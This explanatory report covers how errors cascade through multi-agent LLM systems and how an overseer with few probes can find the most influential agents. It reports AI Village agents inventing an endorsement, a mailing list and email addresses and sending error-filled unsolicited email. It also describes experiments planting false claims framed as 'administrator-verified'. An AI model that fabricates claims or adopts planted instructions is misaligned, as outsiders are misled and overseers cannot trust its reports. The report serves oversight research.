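# Finding the agents whose errors spread furthest in a multi-agent AI system when only a few probes are possible

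## What is an influential agent, and what counts as a probe?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work on a common task and read each other's messages. Developers divide work this way partly because they hope agents will catch each other's mistakes. But the messages also spread mistakes, and all the other agents can end up relying on one agent's false claim. An overseer who knew which agents' errors would spread furthest could focus on checking those agents. Finding them requires tests, and an overseer can rarely run many.

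Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how a false claim spread in the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which agents built on leading models share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals, each with its own computer and internet access. The Claude agents emailed aid organisations to promote a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. Only Heifer International answered, and it turned the tool down in two replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents about the refusal but added that Heifer had "validated" the tool, and they adopted this claim. Claude Opus 4.1's memory contained both the claim and a refusal that Opus had itself received from Heifer, but after tens of emails Opus was still describing the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

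Part of the mechanism is compression. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, after enough summaries only the conclusion survives, and the next agent receives it without the doubts. Content also decays without any single identifiable mistake. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite asked it the same ten factual questions per article. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so this rate of decay is weak evidence about current models.

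### Agents, graphs and adoption

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines an AI agent as an AI system that observes an environment and acts on it, often towards a specified goal. In the systems this report covers, a large language model makes the decisions. It takes in text (instructions, tool results, other agents' messages) and produces text or commands.

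The interaction graph has a node for each agent and an arrow from one agent to another when the second reads the first one's output. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds such a graph from logs that show which messages entered each agent's context, the text the model works from when it writes.

An agent adopts an error when it states the error or relies on it in its own output. Xie and colleagues test for reliance by asking whether the agent's conclusion or action would collapse without the claim in its context. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it has not adopted it. Reliance has to count because an agent can act on an error without stating it. In another AI Village episode, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people, and all four agents then spent four days trying to recover it, according to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized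 Event*. An agent that searches a shared drive for a file that never existed has adopted the error, even if it never writes a false sentence about the file. Measuring adoption therefore takes more than a search for matching words, which would miss much of it.

The agent at which an error starts is the seed, whether the agent slipped by itself or a tester put the error there. When other agents adopt the error from the seed, and further agents from them, the result is an error cascade. An agent's influence is the expected number of agents that adopt an error that starts there, with the seed itself included. For a set of seeds $S$, Eckles, Esfandiari and colleagues (2019), in *Seeding with Costly Network Information*, write it as

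$$\Gamma(S)=\sum_{v}\phi(v,S),$$

where $\phi(v,S)$ is the probability that agent $v$ ends up adopting. Their subject is the spread of products and habits among people, where whoever picks the seeds wants the spread to be large. An overseer of AI agents needs the same number for the opposite purpose.

How far an error spreads can depend heavily on where it starts. In a star-shaped system that Xie and colleagues built with the LangGraph framework, the infection rate was 100% when they placed an error at the central supervisor and 9.7% when they placed it at a worker. According to *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), spread also depends on how strongly agents trust what their neighbours write and how many rounds they exchange.

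### A team of thirteen

The later arguments use a small invented team as an example. A planner, P, hands out work to three team leads, A, B and C. Each lead has three workers, named A1, A2 and A3 under A, and likewise under B and C. Messages pass both ways along each reporting line and nowhere else, so a worker under A can affect a worker under B only through A, then P, then B.

Suppose an agent that has adopted an error gets one chance to pass it along each of its lines, and each chance succeeds with probability 0.5, independently of the others. This is the simplest of several formal models of spread. An error that starts at P then reaches 4.75 agents on average: P itself, half of the three leads, and a quarter of the nine workers. The average is 4.25 for an error that starts at a lead and about 2.88 for one that starts at a worker.

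### Four agents that are easy to confuse

A team's "weak link" can mean any of four agents. Suppose that worker A1 depends on a poor search tool and introduces an error in 30 of 100 runs, while each of the other twelve agents does so in 1 of 100. Suppose also that yesterday's run failed, and that its trace (the record of messages and actions) shows the trouble started when C2 misread a date.

- The agent whose errors would spread furthest is P.
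- The agent where the past error began is C2. That is a fact about one run, and tomorrow's failure may start elsewhere.
- The agent most likely to err is A1.
- The agent most likely to receive other agents' errors is A, because it works next to A1. On average A adopts 0.18 errors per run that began elsewhere, against 0.11 for P.

An agent's influence is how far an error would spread if it started there, regardless of how often errors do start there. Multiplying influence by error rate gives about 0.86 adoptions per run for A1 and about 0.05 for P, so an overseer who only wanted fewer wrong statements next week should repair A1's search tool and leave P alone. Influence matters most when error rates are unknown or liable to change, as after a model update, or when an attacker chooses where the error goes in. Xie and colleagues model an attacker who picks both the agent and the moment.

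In a graph with two-way lines, nodes that spread errors widely also tend to receive many. If all thirteen agents erred equally often, P would rank first for both spreading and receiving, since an error is as likely to travel from P to a worker as from that worker to P. Holme (2017), in *Three faces of node importance in network epidemiology*, notes that a node with more neighbours can infect more nodes and can catch an infection from more of them. He also examined every connected graph of three to seven nodes and found one with seven in which the best spreader, the best node to remove and the best early detector are three different nodes. They differed only within a narrow range of infection rates, and at low rates a single node ranked first on all three measures. Spreading and receiving diverge much more easily in a graph with one-way arrows. For example, an agent that reads everyone's work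 and writes a final report that no other agent reads is highly exposed to errors but has an influence of exactly 1.

The origin of a past failure is also a poor guide to influence. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the origin as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. The paper found that in many failed runs several agents had made mistakes, so even identifying the origin takes judgement. *IF-MAP* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined which single agent is most worth improving. It altered agents' prompts one at a time, measured how strongly the whole system's score responded, and improved the agent with the strongest response. This raised the score by an average of 3.81 percentage points across six workflows, compared with 3.30 for the best rival method, 2.72 when the agent was chosen by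 an all-at-once reading of failed runs, and 1.85 when it was chosen at random. Blame for past failures therefore gives some information about where a change matters, but clearly less than a direct test does. The margin over the best rival method is modest, and response to a new prompt is related to influence but is not the same quantity.

### What an overseer can pay for

A probe is one paid-for observation of the system. Five kinds recur in the literature.

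| Probe | What the overseer does | What comes back | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an agent's connections | Looks up whom the agent reads and who reads it | Every line at that agent, but not how often errors cross it | Access to logs or configuration |
| Edge query | Asks for one connection of one agent | A single line | The same access, in smaller units |
| Spread query | Starts a cascade at one agent and checks all agents for adoption | Who adopted, but not by which path | A full run, plus a judgement on every agent's output |
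| Error injection | Places a known error in one agent's input or output and compares the run with an unaltered one | The difference the error made, in the final answer or along the way | At least two full runs |
| Reading a trace | Follows the messages of a completed run | The course of errors that really occurred | Hours of reading, or many tokens |

Eckles and colleagues introduced the edge query and the spread query as defined here. They illustrate a spread query with a person who receives traceable coupons to hand out. The experimenter later sees who used a coupon but not who gave it to them. Suppose a spread query at A1 returns A1, A, P and B as adopters. Without a map of the team, the overseer cannot tell whether B got the error from P or directly from A. Knowing which agents adopted the error is still more useful than knowing only that four did, because agents that appear in cascades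 from many different seeds are probably well placed to start large cascades.

Error injection is the usual way to carry out a spread query on language-model agents, but the two differ because an injection test may check only the final answer, which shows damage to the task but little about how many agents adopted the error along the way. Injection adds a comparison with an unaltered run. Xie and colleagues traced a plausible but outdated notice about a data-source migration, which no agent would be likely to come up with alone. With a more ordinary falsehood, the unaltered run is essential because agents might produce the falsehood without the injection. Tekofsky found that the Claude agents also invented endorsements in a separate campaign for a puzzle game, where no misleading message from Sonnet 4.5 had prompted them. Some of the boasting about Heifer might therefore have appeared anyway,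 and the record of a single run cannot show how much.

Using traces requires no new run, but reading them takes time. In Zhang and colleagues' study, three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. Language models can do the reading instead, using from 17,106 to 149,177 tokens depending on the method. Traces also cover only the errors that occurred, so if P made no mistake in the recorded runs, they contain no cascade that began at P.

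### Why the budget is small

Most informative probes require running the whole system. Mao and colleagues tested up to ten variants of each agent's prompt, and ran the complete workflow over a set of tasks for each variant. On the team of thirteen, that would mean running up to 130 altered systems on the full task set. This can still be worthwhile, because their method used 74.2% fewer tokens of the smaller of their two models than optimising every agent's prompt would have, though that alternative requires a great deal of computation.

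Outputs also vary from run to run, so a single test is weak evidence of an agent's influence. In one run out of eight, all three leads ignore an error that starts at P, and it spreads no further. In about one run out of fifteen, it reaches nine agents or more. The number of adopters has a standard deviation of about 2.4 whether the error starts at P or at a lead, while the two averages differ by only 0.5. An overseer who only averaged the counts would need roughly 185 runs from each starting point before that difference was twice its standard error.

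Permission can also limit which probes are possible. If one firm runs the planner and another runs the workers, neither can rerun the other's agents or read all their messages. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks*, part of its 2026 funding priorities, calls for ways to evaluate how susceptible networks of agents are to cascading failures. The companion page *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* calls for tools that can trace failures back to particular agents, interactions or chains of delegation, even with several principals and only partial observation.

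Tests on a live system can also do harm. In two weeks the Claude agents in the AI Village tried to send about 300 emails to aid organisations and games journalists, most of which contained factual errors. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses, and the organisers have since told them to stop sending unsolicited email. An error planted by a tester can reach outsiders in the same way. Testing a copy of the system with its outside connections cut is safer, but the copy may not behave like the original.

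### The search problem

The overseer can run at most $q$ probes and watch at most $k$ agents. The overseer must name $k$ agents whose joint influence is close to the maximum for any group of $k$ agents. The probes may be chosen one at a time, using earlier results to guide later ones.

"Joint" matters because cascades overlap. In the team of thirteen, P is the best single agent, but the best pair is A and B. Errors that start at both A and B reach 6.69 agents on average, compared with 6.0 for P and A, because P would already reach many of the agents that A would reach. Ranking agents individually and taking the top $k$ can therefore give the wrong set.

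The goal is only to get close to the maximum influence because the probe budget is limited. Eckles and colleagues count a set as good enough if its influence is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the maximum. An overseer who names lead A instead of P still gets 89% of the maximum, and recovering the rest would not be worth hundreds of runs. Even an agent drawn at random from this team has on average 70% of P's influence. Searching is worthwhile in larger systems where influence is more uneven, because a random draw does far worse there. However, Eckles and colleagues proved that on some graphs no small number of probes can guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximum.

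## How can the spread of an error be modelled?

Influence is the expected number of agents that adopt an error, so computing it requires a rule for how errors pass between agents. The two best-known rules come from research on how products and ideas spread among people. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos studied both in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003), where they asked which few people a marketer should give free samples to. An overseer of AI agents can use either rule, depending on whether one bad message is enough to make an agent adopt an error or several sources have to agree.

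### When one message is enough

The independent cascade model moves in steps. An agent that has just adopted the error gets one chance to pass it to each of its readers that has not yet adopted it. An attempt by agent $v$ to pass the error to reader $w$ succeeds with a fixed probability $p_{v,w}$, regardless of what has happened elsewhere. If several new adopters can reach the same reader, they try one after another, in any order. The cascade ends when a step produces no new adopters.

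The team of thirteen already follows this rule, with a probability of 0.5 on every line. In one possible run, P adopts an error and tries A, B and C, but only A adopts it. A then tries its three workers, and A1 and A3 adopt it. These two have no agents left to try, so the run ends with four adopters.

Kempe and colleagues found a simpler way to look at the process. Each line's coin matters at most once, so it makes no difference whether the coins fall during the cascade or all at the start. Toss them all first and keep only the lines where the chance succeeds. An agent then adopts exactly when an unbroken chain of these "live" lines leads to it from a seed. In the team of thirteen only one route joins any two agents, so an agent $d$ lines away from the seed adopts with probability $0.5^d$. Adding up these probabilities gives the influence of each kind of agent:

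$$\Gamma(\text{P})=1+3(0.5)+9(0.25)=4.75$$

$$\Gamma(\text{A})=1+4(0.5)+2(0.25)+6(0.125)=4.25$$

$$\Gamma(\text{A1})=1+0.5+3(0.25)+2(0.125)+6(0.0625)=2.875$$

In a graph with loops, many routes overlap, which makes the sum harder to calculate. Kempe and colleagues knew of no efficient exact method, so they simulated the process 10,000 times for every set of seeds they considered. Such simulations take little compute, but they require the graph and the probabilities on its lines, and an overseer with few probes may know neither.

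### When messages add up

In the linear threshold model, an agent $v$ gives a weight $b_{v,w}$ to each agent $w$ that it reads, and its weights total at most 1. Before the run it also draws a threshold at random, evenly between 0 and 1. It adopts the error once the adopters among its sources have a combined weight that reaches the threshold:

$$\sum_{w \text{ has adopted}} b_{v,w}\ \ge\ \theta_v .$$

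Once the thresholds are drawn, the rest of the run is deterministic. The random draw represents the overseer's ignorance of how easily each agent adopts an error.

Lead A, for example, reads four agents. Under independent cascade, its chance of adopting the error is 0.5 if one of them has adopted it, 0.75 if two have and 0.875 if three have. Under linear threshold with equal weights, the chances are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and A is certain to adopt the error once all four have. With equal weights, each source therefore has less influence the more sources an agent reads.

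This is enough to change which agent is most influential. If every agent weights its sources equally, P has an influence of 4 under linear threshold, a lead 5 and a worker 2. The ranking changes because each worker reads only its lead and so always adopts what the lead has adopted, whereas each lead gives P's message only a quarter of the total weight. An overseer who could watch only one agent should therefore watch P under independent cascade and a lead under linear threshold, even though the graph is the same.

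### Choosing more than one agent

An overseer who can watch two agents wants the pair with the largest joint influence. The obvious method is greedy: take the best single agent, then add whichever agent raises the total most. Under independent cascade, greedy takes P and has 4.75. Adding a lead then gains 1.25, and so does adding a worker, so greedy stops at 6.0. The best pair is two leads:

$$\Gamma(\{\text{A},\text{B}\})=2+6(0.5)+0.75+0.375+3(0.1875)\approx 6.69 .$$

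The terms are the two seeds, their six workers, P, lead C and C's three workers.

Because cascades overlap, each further seed is worth less. As the only seed, B reaches 4.25 agents. Added to A, it contributes 2.44, and added to A and P together it contributes 1.25. Mathematicians call a function with this property submodular. Formally, for any agent $v$ and any sets of agents $S\subseteq T$,

$$\Gamma(S\cup\{v\})-\Gamma(S)\ \ge\ \Gamma(T\cup\{v\})-\Gamma(T).$$

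The live-line picture shows why influence under independent cascade always behaves like this. Once the coins have been tossed, each seed reaches a fixed set of agents. A new seed adds only the agents that earlier seeds don't reach, and the more seeds there already are, the fewer such agents remain. Averaging over all possible coin tosses preserves the inequality. Kempe and colleagues gave a similar proof for the linear threshold model, in which each agent picks at most one of its sources at random and can receive the error only from that source.

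Submodularity matters because checking every set soon becomes impossible as systems grow. The team has only 78 pairs, but a system of 1,000 agents has about $2.6\times10^{23}$ sets of ten. An efficient exact method is unlikely to exist in general, because Kempe and colleagues proved the problem NP-hard under both models. A method that solved every case efficiently would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The proof for independent cascade uses a graph in which some agents always pass errors to fixed groups of readers. Deciding whether $k$ of these agents can reach every reader is the set cover problem, a standard member of that family.

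Greedy choice, however, always reaches at least $1-1/e$ of the best possible influence, or about 63%. Suppose the best set of $k$ agents has influence $L$ and greedy has so far reached $g$. Adding the whole best set would close the gap of $L-g$, so by diminishing returns at least one of its members would close at least $1/k$ of the gap alone. Greedy picks an agent at least as good as that one. After $k$ picks the remaining gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k L$, which is never more than $L/e$. For pairs the same argument guarantees 75%, and in the team greedy reaches 90%. Estimating influence by simulation weakens the guarantee, but more simulation can make the loss as small as desired.

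The guarantee also holds if some adoptions matter more than others. An overseer might count an adoption by an agent that can send emails ten times as heavily as one by an agent that only drafts text. Greedy choice still achieves at least 63% of the highest possible weighted total.

Kempe and colleagues also tested greedy selection on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers. Under the linear threshold model, it reached about 18% more physicists than choosing those with the most connections, and over 40% more than choosing those closest to everyone else. Many of the best-connected physicists were close together in the network, so seeding all of them was wasteful. Under the independent cascade model, with a 10% chance of spread per joint paper, the first well-chosen seed reached almost a quarter of the network, and further central seeds added hardly anything. With more than twelve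 seeds, choosing at random worked better than choosing the physicists with the most connections.

### When several sources must agree

Neither model requires an agent's sources to agree before it adopts an error. In the linear threshold model, a single source that has adopted the error can be enough if the agent drew a low threshold. A stricter rule fixes the threshold, for example by having an agent adopt the error only when at least half of its sources have.

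Diminishing returns then no longer hold. In the team, an error at P alone does not spread, because P is only one of the four agents that each lead reads. An error at A1 alone does not spread for the same reason. If both start with the error, half of A's sources have adopted it, so A adopts it too, A2 and A3 follow, and the error reaches five agents in total. An overseer who tested one agent at a time would have found both P and A1 harmless.

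No method fixes this in general. Kempe and colleagues built graphs in which a large set of nodes adopts only if every one of a group of gatekeeper nodes does, so seeds that miss a single gatekeeper reach none of the large set. They proved that on such graphs it is NP-hard to find a seed set with even a tiny fraction of the greatest possible influence.

Measurements on language models suggest that this is a practical concern. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, how many of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Boston, and measured how likely it was to accept the forecast too. The probability followed an S-shaped curve. For a plausible forecast, it passed one half at three endorsements from experts or about nine from unreliable peers. Agents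 with a credulous persona accepted the forecast after one endorsement, and agents with a hardened, sceptical persona never accepted it. On the lower part of an S-shaped curve, a second endorsement raises the probability more than the first, so the greedy guarantee does not apply. Independent cascade describes the credulous agents fairly well, because one message is enough to persuade them.

Whether an agent passes on a message also depends on the content. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, had agents running on another small model, mistral:7b, decide whether to share political posts. When one of the three accounts an agent followed had shared a post, the agent shared a statement about gun rights with probability 0.82 but each of three other posts with probability 0.23 at most. The number of sharers also mattered, even when their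 proportion stayed the same. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time, but when 20 of 100 had, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. A linear threshold model with equal weights would treat these two cases alike. An independent cascade model with one fixed probability would depend only on the number of sharers, but Baumann and Starnini found that a rule based only on that number did not fit either.

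Both experiments used small models, and sharing a political post differs from relying on a false premise while working. Still, an overseer should not expect one rule to describe how errors spread throughout a system. The same team may pass on a plausible file name after one mention, but pass on an implausible result only after several agents have repeated it.

### Repeated exposure and recovery

In the independent cascade model, an agent that picks up an error has one chance to pass it to each agent it is linked to. That suits a pipeline in which an agent reads a report once and moves on. It fits a group chat less well, because the error stays in the chat and agents read it again before every turn. The model also leaves out recovery, though agents can drop an error after they check a source or notice a contradiction.

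Xie and colleagues model this situation in rounds. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ holds the error in round $t$. In each round, an agent that holds the error passes it to a given reader with probability $\beta$ and drops it with probability $\delta$.

Take an agent $i$ that does not yet hold the error and one of its sources, $j$. The source holds the error with probability $s_j(t)$ and, if so, passes it on with probability $\beta$, so it fails to convert $i$ with probability $1-\beta s_j(t)$. If the sources act independently, they all fail with a probability equal to the product of these terms, and at least one succeeds with probability

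$$f_i(t)=1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr),$$

where $j$ runs over the agents that $i$ reads. An agent that already holds the error keeps it with probability $1-\delta$. Putting both cases together gives the update for the next round:

$$s_i(t+1)=(1-\delta)\,s_i(t)+\bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)f_i(t).$$

This is a mean-field model, which follows each agent's average state and ignores how agents' states depend on each other. This makes its estimates somewhat inaccurate. Suppose P is the seed in the team of thirteen, with $\beta=0.5$ and no recovery. A's workers can hold the error only if A has already passed it to them, but the formula treats them as independent sources that could pass the error to A. It therefore puts the chance that A has adopted the error by the third round at 0.92, when the exact figure is 0.875.

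To see whether a small error grows at first, suppose that every $s_i(t)$ is close to zero. Products of two such numbers are then negligible, and $f_i(t)$ is approximately $\beta$ times the sum of the sources' probabilities. Write $A$ for the table of connections, with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if $i$ reads $j$, and a 0 otherwise. With $\mathbf{s}(t)$ as the list of all the agents' probabilities and $I$ as the identity matrix, the update becomes

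$$\mathbf{s}(t+1)\approx\bigl((1-\delta)I+\beta A\bigr)\,\mathbf{s}(t).$$

How fast this grows depends on the spectral radius of the graph, written $\rho(A)$. This is the long-run average factor by which the number of messages multiplies each round if every agent forwards everything it receives to all its readers. If one message starts at P in the team of thirteen, the number of copies in successive rounds is 1, 3, 12, 18, 72, 108. From the second number on, the count rises sixfold every two rounds, so the long-run average factor per round is $\sqrt6$, or about 2.45.

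Each round the error therefore grows by a factor of about $(1-\delta)+\beta\rho(A)$, and this exceeds 1 when

$$\beta\,\rho(A)>\delta .$$

If errors crossed each line in the team with probability 0.1 per round, a small error would grow when agents dropped it with probability 0.2 per round and shrink when they dropped it with probability 0.3. If errors crossed each line with the example's usual probability of 0.5, a small error would grow however likely agents were to drop it.

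Xie and colleagues also write the condition as a ratio, $\beta\rho(A)/\delta$, but the ratio becomes unstable when the recovery rate $\delta$ is close to zero, as it was in most of their fits. They describe the indicator as a heuristic for early analysis and do not claim that it predicts risk accurately. It is also weaker for small teams, because one seed is already 8% of a team of thirteen agents and the early phase that the condition describes ends almost immediately.

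The condition's main limitation for the overseer's search is that it has no term for individual agents. The overseer can use it to classify a system as prone to cascades, but not to rank the agents. Xie and colleagues use the graph's principal eigenvector for that ranking.

### What added links do to growth

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, derive a similar condition from a more detailed model. An agent in their model can receive a claim without yet using it, reject it before passing it on, or correct it later and then lose the correction, for example when the correction drops out of its context. When all agents are alike, an error grows if $q\,\tau\,\rho(A)>1$, where $q$ is the chance that an agent exposed to the error adopts it, and $\tau$ is the total exposure an adopter causes along one line before it corrects itself. The product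 $q\tau$ corresponds to $\beta/\delta$ in the model of Xie and colleagues.

The effect of the graph on an error's spread depends on how agents send messages. If each line carries a fixed amount of exposure, more lines mean faster growth. If each sender instead divides a fixed amount among its readers, the growth factor is the same for every graph in which all agents send to someone. The first case fits a planner that posts to a shared channel, because every reader gets the full message. The second is closer to a planner that can write only ten private messages before a deadline.

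Niu and colleagues also simulated networks of 32 agents and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents adopted the error. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs with a growth factor of 0.64 and in 19.6% with a factor of 1.2. Crossing the growth threshold therefore makes large cascades more likely, but even at 1.2, where errors grow on average, most died out early.

### Reach and speed

In the model of Xie and colleagues, attempts to pass on the error are independent, as in the cascade model, but they repeat every round, and agents can recover. The repeated attempts greatly change what influence means. If no agent ever drops the error, every agent downstream of the seed eventually adopts it, however low the probability that a line carries it in any one round.

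The table gives the expected number of adopters in the team of thirteen when each line has a 0.5 chance of carrying the error on each try. Each line gets one try in total in the second column and one try per round in the later columns, where no agent recovers. The values are exact and do not use the mean-field shortcut.

| Seed | One chance in total | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 15 rounds |
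|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4.75 | 5.50 | 11.22 | 12.90 | 13.00 |
| A lead | 4.25 | 4.50 | 9.50 | 12.65 | 12.98 |
| A worker | 2.88 | 2.50 | 6.53 | 11.83 | 12.89 |

With one chance per line, an error from a worker reaches 61% as many agents as one from P. With repeated chances, the figure is 58% after five rounds, 92% after ten and 99% after fifteen. By then, watching P instead of a worker makes almost no difference to how far an error spreads, but it still affects how soon the error spreads and so how long the overseer has to step in.

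How much this matters depends on when the work ends. If the team delivers its answer after five rounds, an error that spreads faster reaches more agents, so P is a much more dangerous starting point than a worker. If the agents share a chat for weeks, nearly any seed can reach everyone. The exceptions are agents that few or no others read, which are common in graphs with one-way arrows.

Position matters somewhat more when agents can recover, because an error may be dropped before it spreads. Suppose an adopter drops the error with probability 0.1 per round. A worker that starts with the error will drop it before passing it to anyone about 9% of the time. For P, which has three lines to try each round, the figure is about 1.4%. But once an error has spread widely, recovery may be weaker than a constant $\delta$ implies. Banerjee and Moghaddas placed 30 agents on a network and gradually added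 permanent believers until all the agents accepted a claim. When they removed the permanent believers, the whole group went on believing the claim, even when it was implausible.

If final reach no longer distinguishes the agents, an overseer can count how long agents spend in error. Kempe and colleagues did this for processes in which people can both adopt and drop a behaviour. They drew a separate copy of each person for every time step, with arrows only from one step to the next, and counted every copy that holds the behaviour. Five rounds of the thirteen-agent team would become 65 nodes. The enlarged graph has no loops, and the greedy guarantee carries over wherever it holds for the version without recovery. In the process behind the table, an error at P leads to about 100 agent-rounds spent in error over the first ten rounds, compared with about 70 for an error at a worker. This difference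 remains visible after the final counts have nearly converged.

An alternative to contagion models uses a similar unrolling. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat every call to an agent as its own node, so that rounds of feedback become a one-way graph of finite length. They inject errors, and a language model scores how far each agent's input and output depart from the unaltered run, on a scale from 0 to 1. From these scores they estimate how strongly each agent amplifies or dampens an error that reaches it. They multiply these estimates along each path and add the products. The method doesn't need a shared $\beta$ or a yes-or-no test for adoption, but it assumes that an agent's response to an error is proportional to the error's size. An agent that responds only to errors above some threshold would violate this assumption.

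Across test conditions, the predicted and measured responses of whole systems had an average rank correlation of 0.84, against 0.47 for a regression that left out the individual agents. Fitting the model takes a lot of data. Yu and colleagues' benchmark sets aside 100 questions per subject area for fitting alone, and every question needs a pair of runs with a measurement at each agent.

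## Do errors among language-model agents spread as the models say?

Contagion models can reproduce how fast a piece of text spreads through a small team of language-model agents. There is much weaker evidence that they can identify which agent's errors would spread furthest. Agents also rework errors into new forms, resist some claims and correct others, and simple contagion models capture these behaviors badly or not at all.

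### How closely the contagion model fits

Xie and colleagues tested their round-by-round model on teams of five agents that exchanged messages for five rounds, with 20 runs per graph. They planted a random codeword unrelated to the task and counted an agent as infected once the exact codeword appeared in its output. They then chose the passing rate $\beta$ and the recovery rate $\delta$ that best fit the model's curve to the observed share of infected agents.

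| Graph | $\beta$ | $\delta$ | Mean squared error | Share infected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 0.0008 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.0008 | 92% |
| Chain with some return lines | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0.0045 | 82% |
| Mesh (everyone reads everyone) | 0.37 | 0.025 | 0.0016 | 98% |

The fitted curves typically miss the observed shares by about 3 percentage points in the best cases and 7 in the worst. The match is close, but it is not a demanding test because each curve has only four points and the model has two adjustable numbers. Because a codeword is neither true nor false, agents also have no reason to question it, so the tiny values of $\delta$ are not evidence that agents fail to correct real errors.

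The fits also cannot show whether the model ranks agents correctly. Xie and colleagues start the fitted model with every agent equally likely to hold the codeword, at the share they observed after the first round, so the seed's position has no effect on the fit. A rough check suggests that the model is wrong about the effect of position. With the values fitted to the star, it predicts that an error starting at an outer agent will reach about 97% of the team within five rounds. When Xie and colleagues planted a false notice at a worker in two star-shaped systems, the infection rate was 15.9% in one built with the CrewAI framework and 9.7% in LangGraph. The comparison is imperfect because the planted text differed and LangGraph's supervisor chooses which worker acts next. But that choice is part of how errors spread. A worker's error spreads only if the supervisor calls on the worker and then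 repeats what it wrote, and a model with a single $\beta$ for both directions leaves this out.

$\beta$ also does not carry over from one system to another. On the same codeword test, it is 0.92 in the chain and 0.37 in the mesh. This may be because a message has less influence when an agent reads four others at once, as the linear threshold model assumes. An overseer who measured $\beta$ in a pipeline and used it for a group chat would overestimate how fast errors spread.

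Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to logs of real attacks, where the planted text was a harmful instruction inside an actual task. The mean squared error rose to 0.029 on average, a typical miss of about 17 percentage points. Estimates of recovery, $\delta$, differ between fits to undefended runs of the same framework. They are 0.000 and 0.08 for LangGraph, and 0.002 and 0.10 for AutoGen. All four fits put the system above the threshold for early growth, but how far above is unknown.

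### An error in the instructions

In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues planted the outdated notice about a data-source migration in teams of three or four agents, built with six different frameworks. With five of the six, every agent became infected in every run. With LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents became infected, with a standard deviation of 22.1 percentage points. The notice spread even though several teams included a reviewer or a quality checker.

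In chains, the share of infected agents rose one agent at a time. In stars, it jumped as soon as the hub adopted the notice, and in meshes nearly all agents had adopted it within three steps. Any team whose agents repeat what they read would produce these curves, so the curves confirm who reads whom but give little evidence of what persuades an agent.

The design's main weakness is that Xie and colleagues put the notice in the first agent's system-level instructions, the standing text with which a developer tells a model what to do. Models learn to give such text priority over ordinary messages, so the first agent adopted the notice mostly because it was following instructions. The other agents received the notice in messages, but from another agent that stated it as a fact about the project, and it's hard to see how they could have found out that it was out of date.

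In another experiment in the same paper, the false claim arrived as an ordinary message, and Xie and colleagues counted how often it ended up in the final product. When they inserted the claim plainly, it almost never did. The main exception was MetaGPT on multi-step mathematics, at 46.7%. When they presented the claim as company policy or as verified by an administrator, the rate was between 85% and 100% in every framework except CrewAI, where it was between 32% and 52%. Although CrewAI and LangGraph are both star networks, LangGraph's rate was 100% on all three kinds of task.

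The 100% figures therefore describe claims that are presented with authority and that nothing contradicts. An agent's own mistake probably falls between the two kinds of message. It carries no policy label, but it comes from another agent in the normal course of work, so other agents have less reason to suspect it than a stray message from outside. The wording of an error can evidently change its spread more than changing the graph would. An overseer comparing agents should therefore plant the same error, in the same words, at each one.

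### Errors that change form

Unlike a codeword, which is either in an output or not, a wrong number can turn into something else. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed wrong figures along a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst computed changes and ratios, a writer turned the results into prose, and a reviewer checked the prose for consistency. Each agent received only the text of the one before it.

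In their example, the researcher puts Boeing's cost of goods at 71.2 billion dollars when the true figure is 63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to compute an 8.3% rise. The writer attributes the rise to supply-chain trouble, and the reviewer approves the reasoning. If a later edit removes the 71.2 billion, a search for the planted figure finds nothing, though the false conclusion remains.

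Singh and Pawar treat these forms as four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible error. Their model is a Markov process, so an error's chance of reaching the next state depends only on its current state. To measure these chances, they altered 346 figures across 140 questions just after the researcher's step, shifting dollar amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. An automatic check compared the text with the true figures at each handoff. It missed 24.6% of the errors between researcher and analyst, 48.3% between analyst and writer, and 89.3% between writer and reviewer.

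These escape rates describe the checks, not the chance that an agent passes an error on. The Markov assumption also fits poorly. Multiplying the three rates predicts that 10.6% of the errors survive, but 16.2% did. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to rounding and reformatted numbers, but their results point to a further cause. The first check alone caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. If the later checks had worked independently of the first, the three would have caught about 89%. Whatever made the first check miss an error mostly made the others miss it too, so an error's chance of escaping a check depends on its history as well as its present form.

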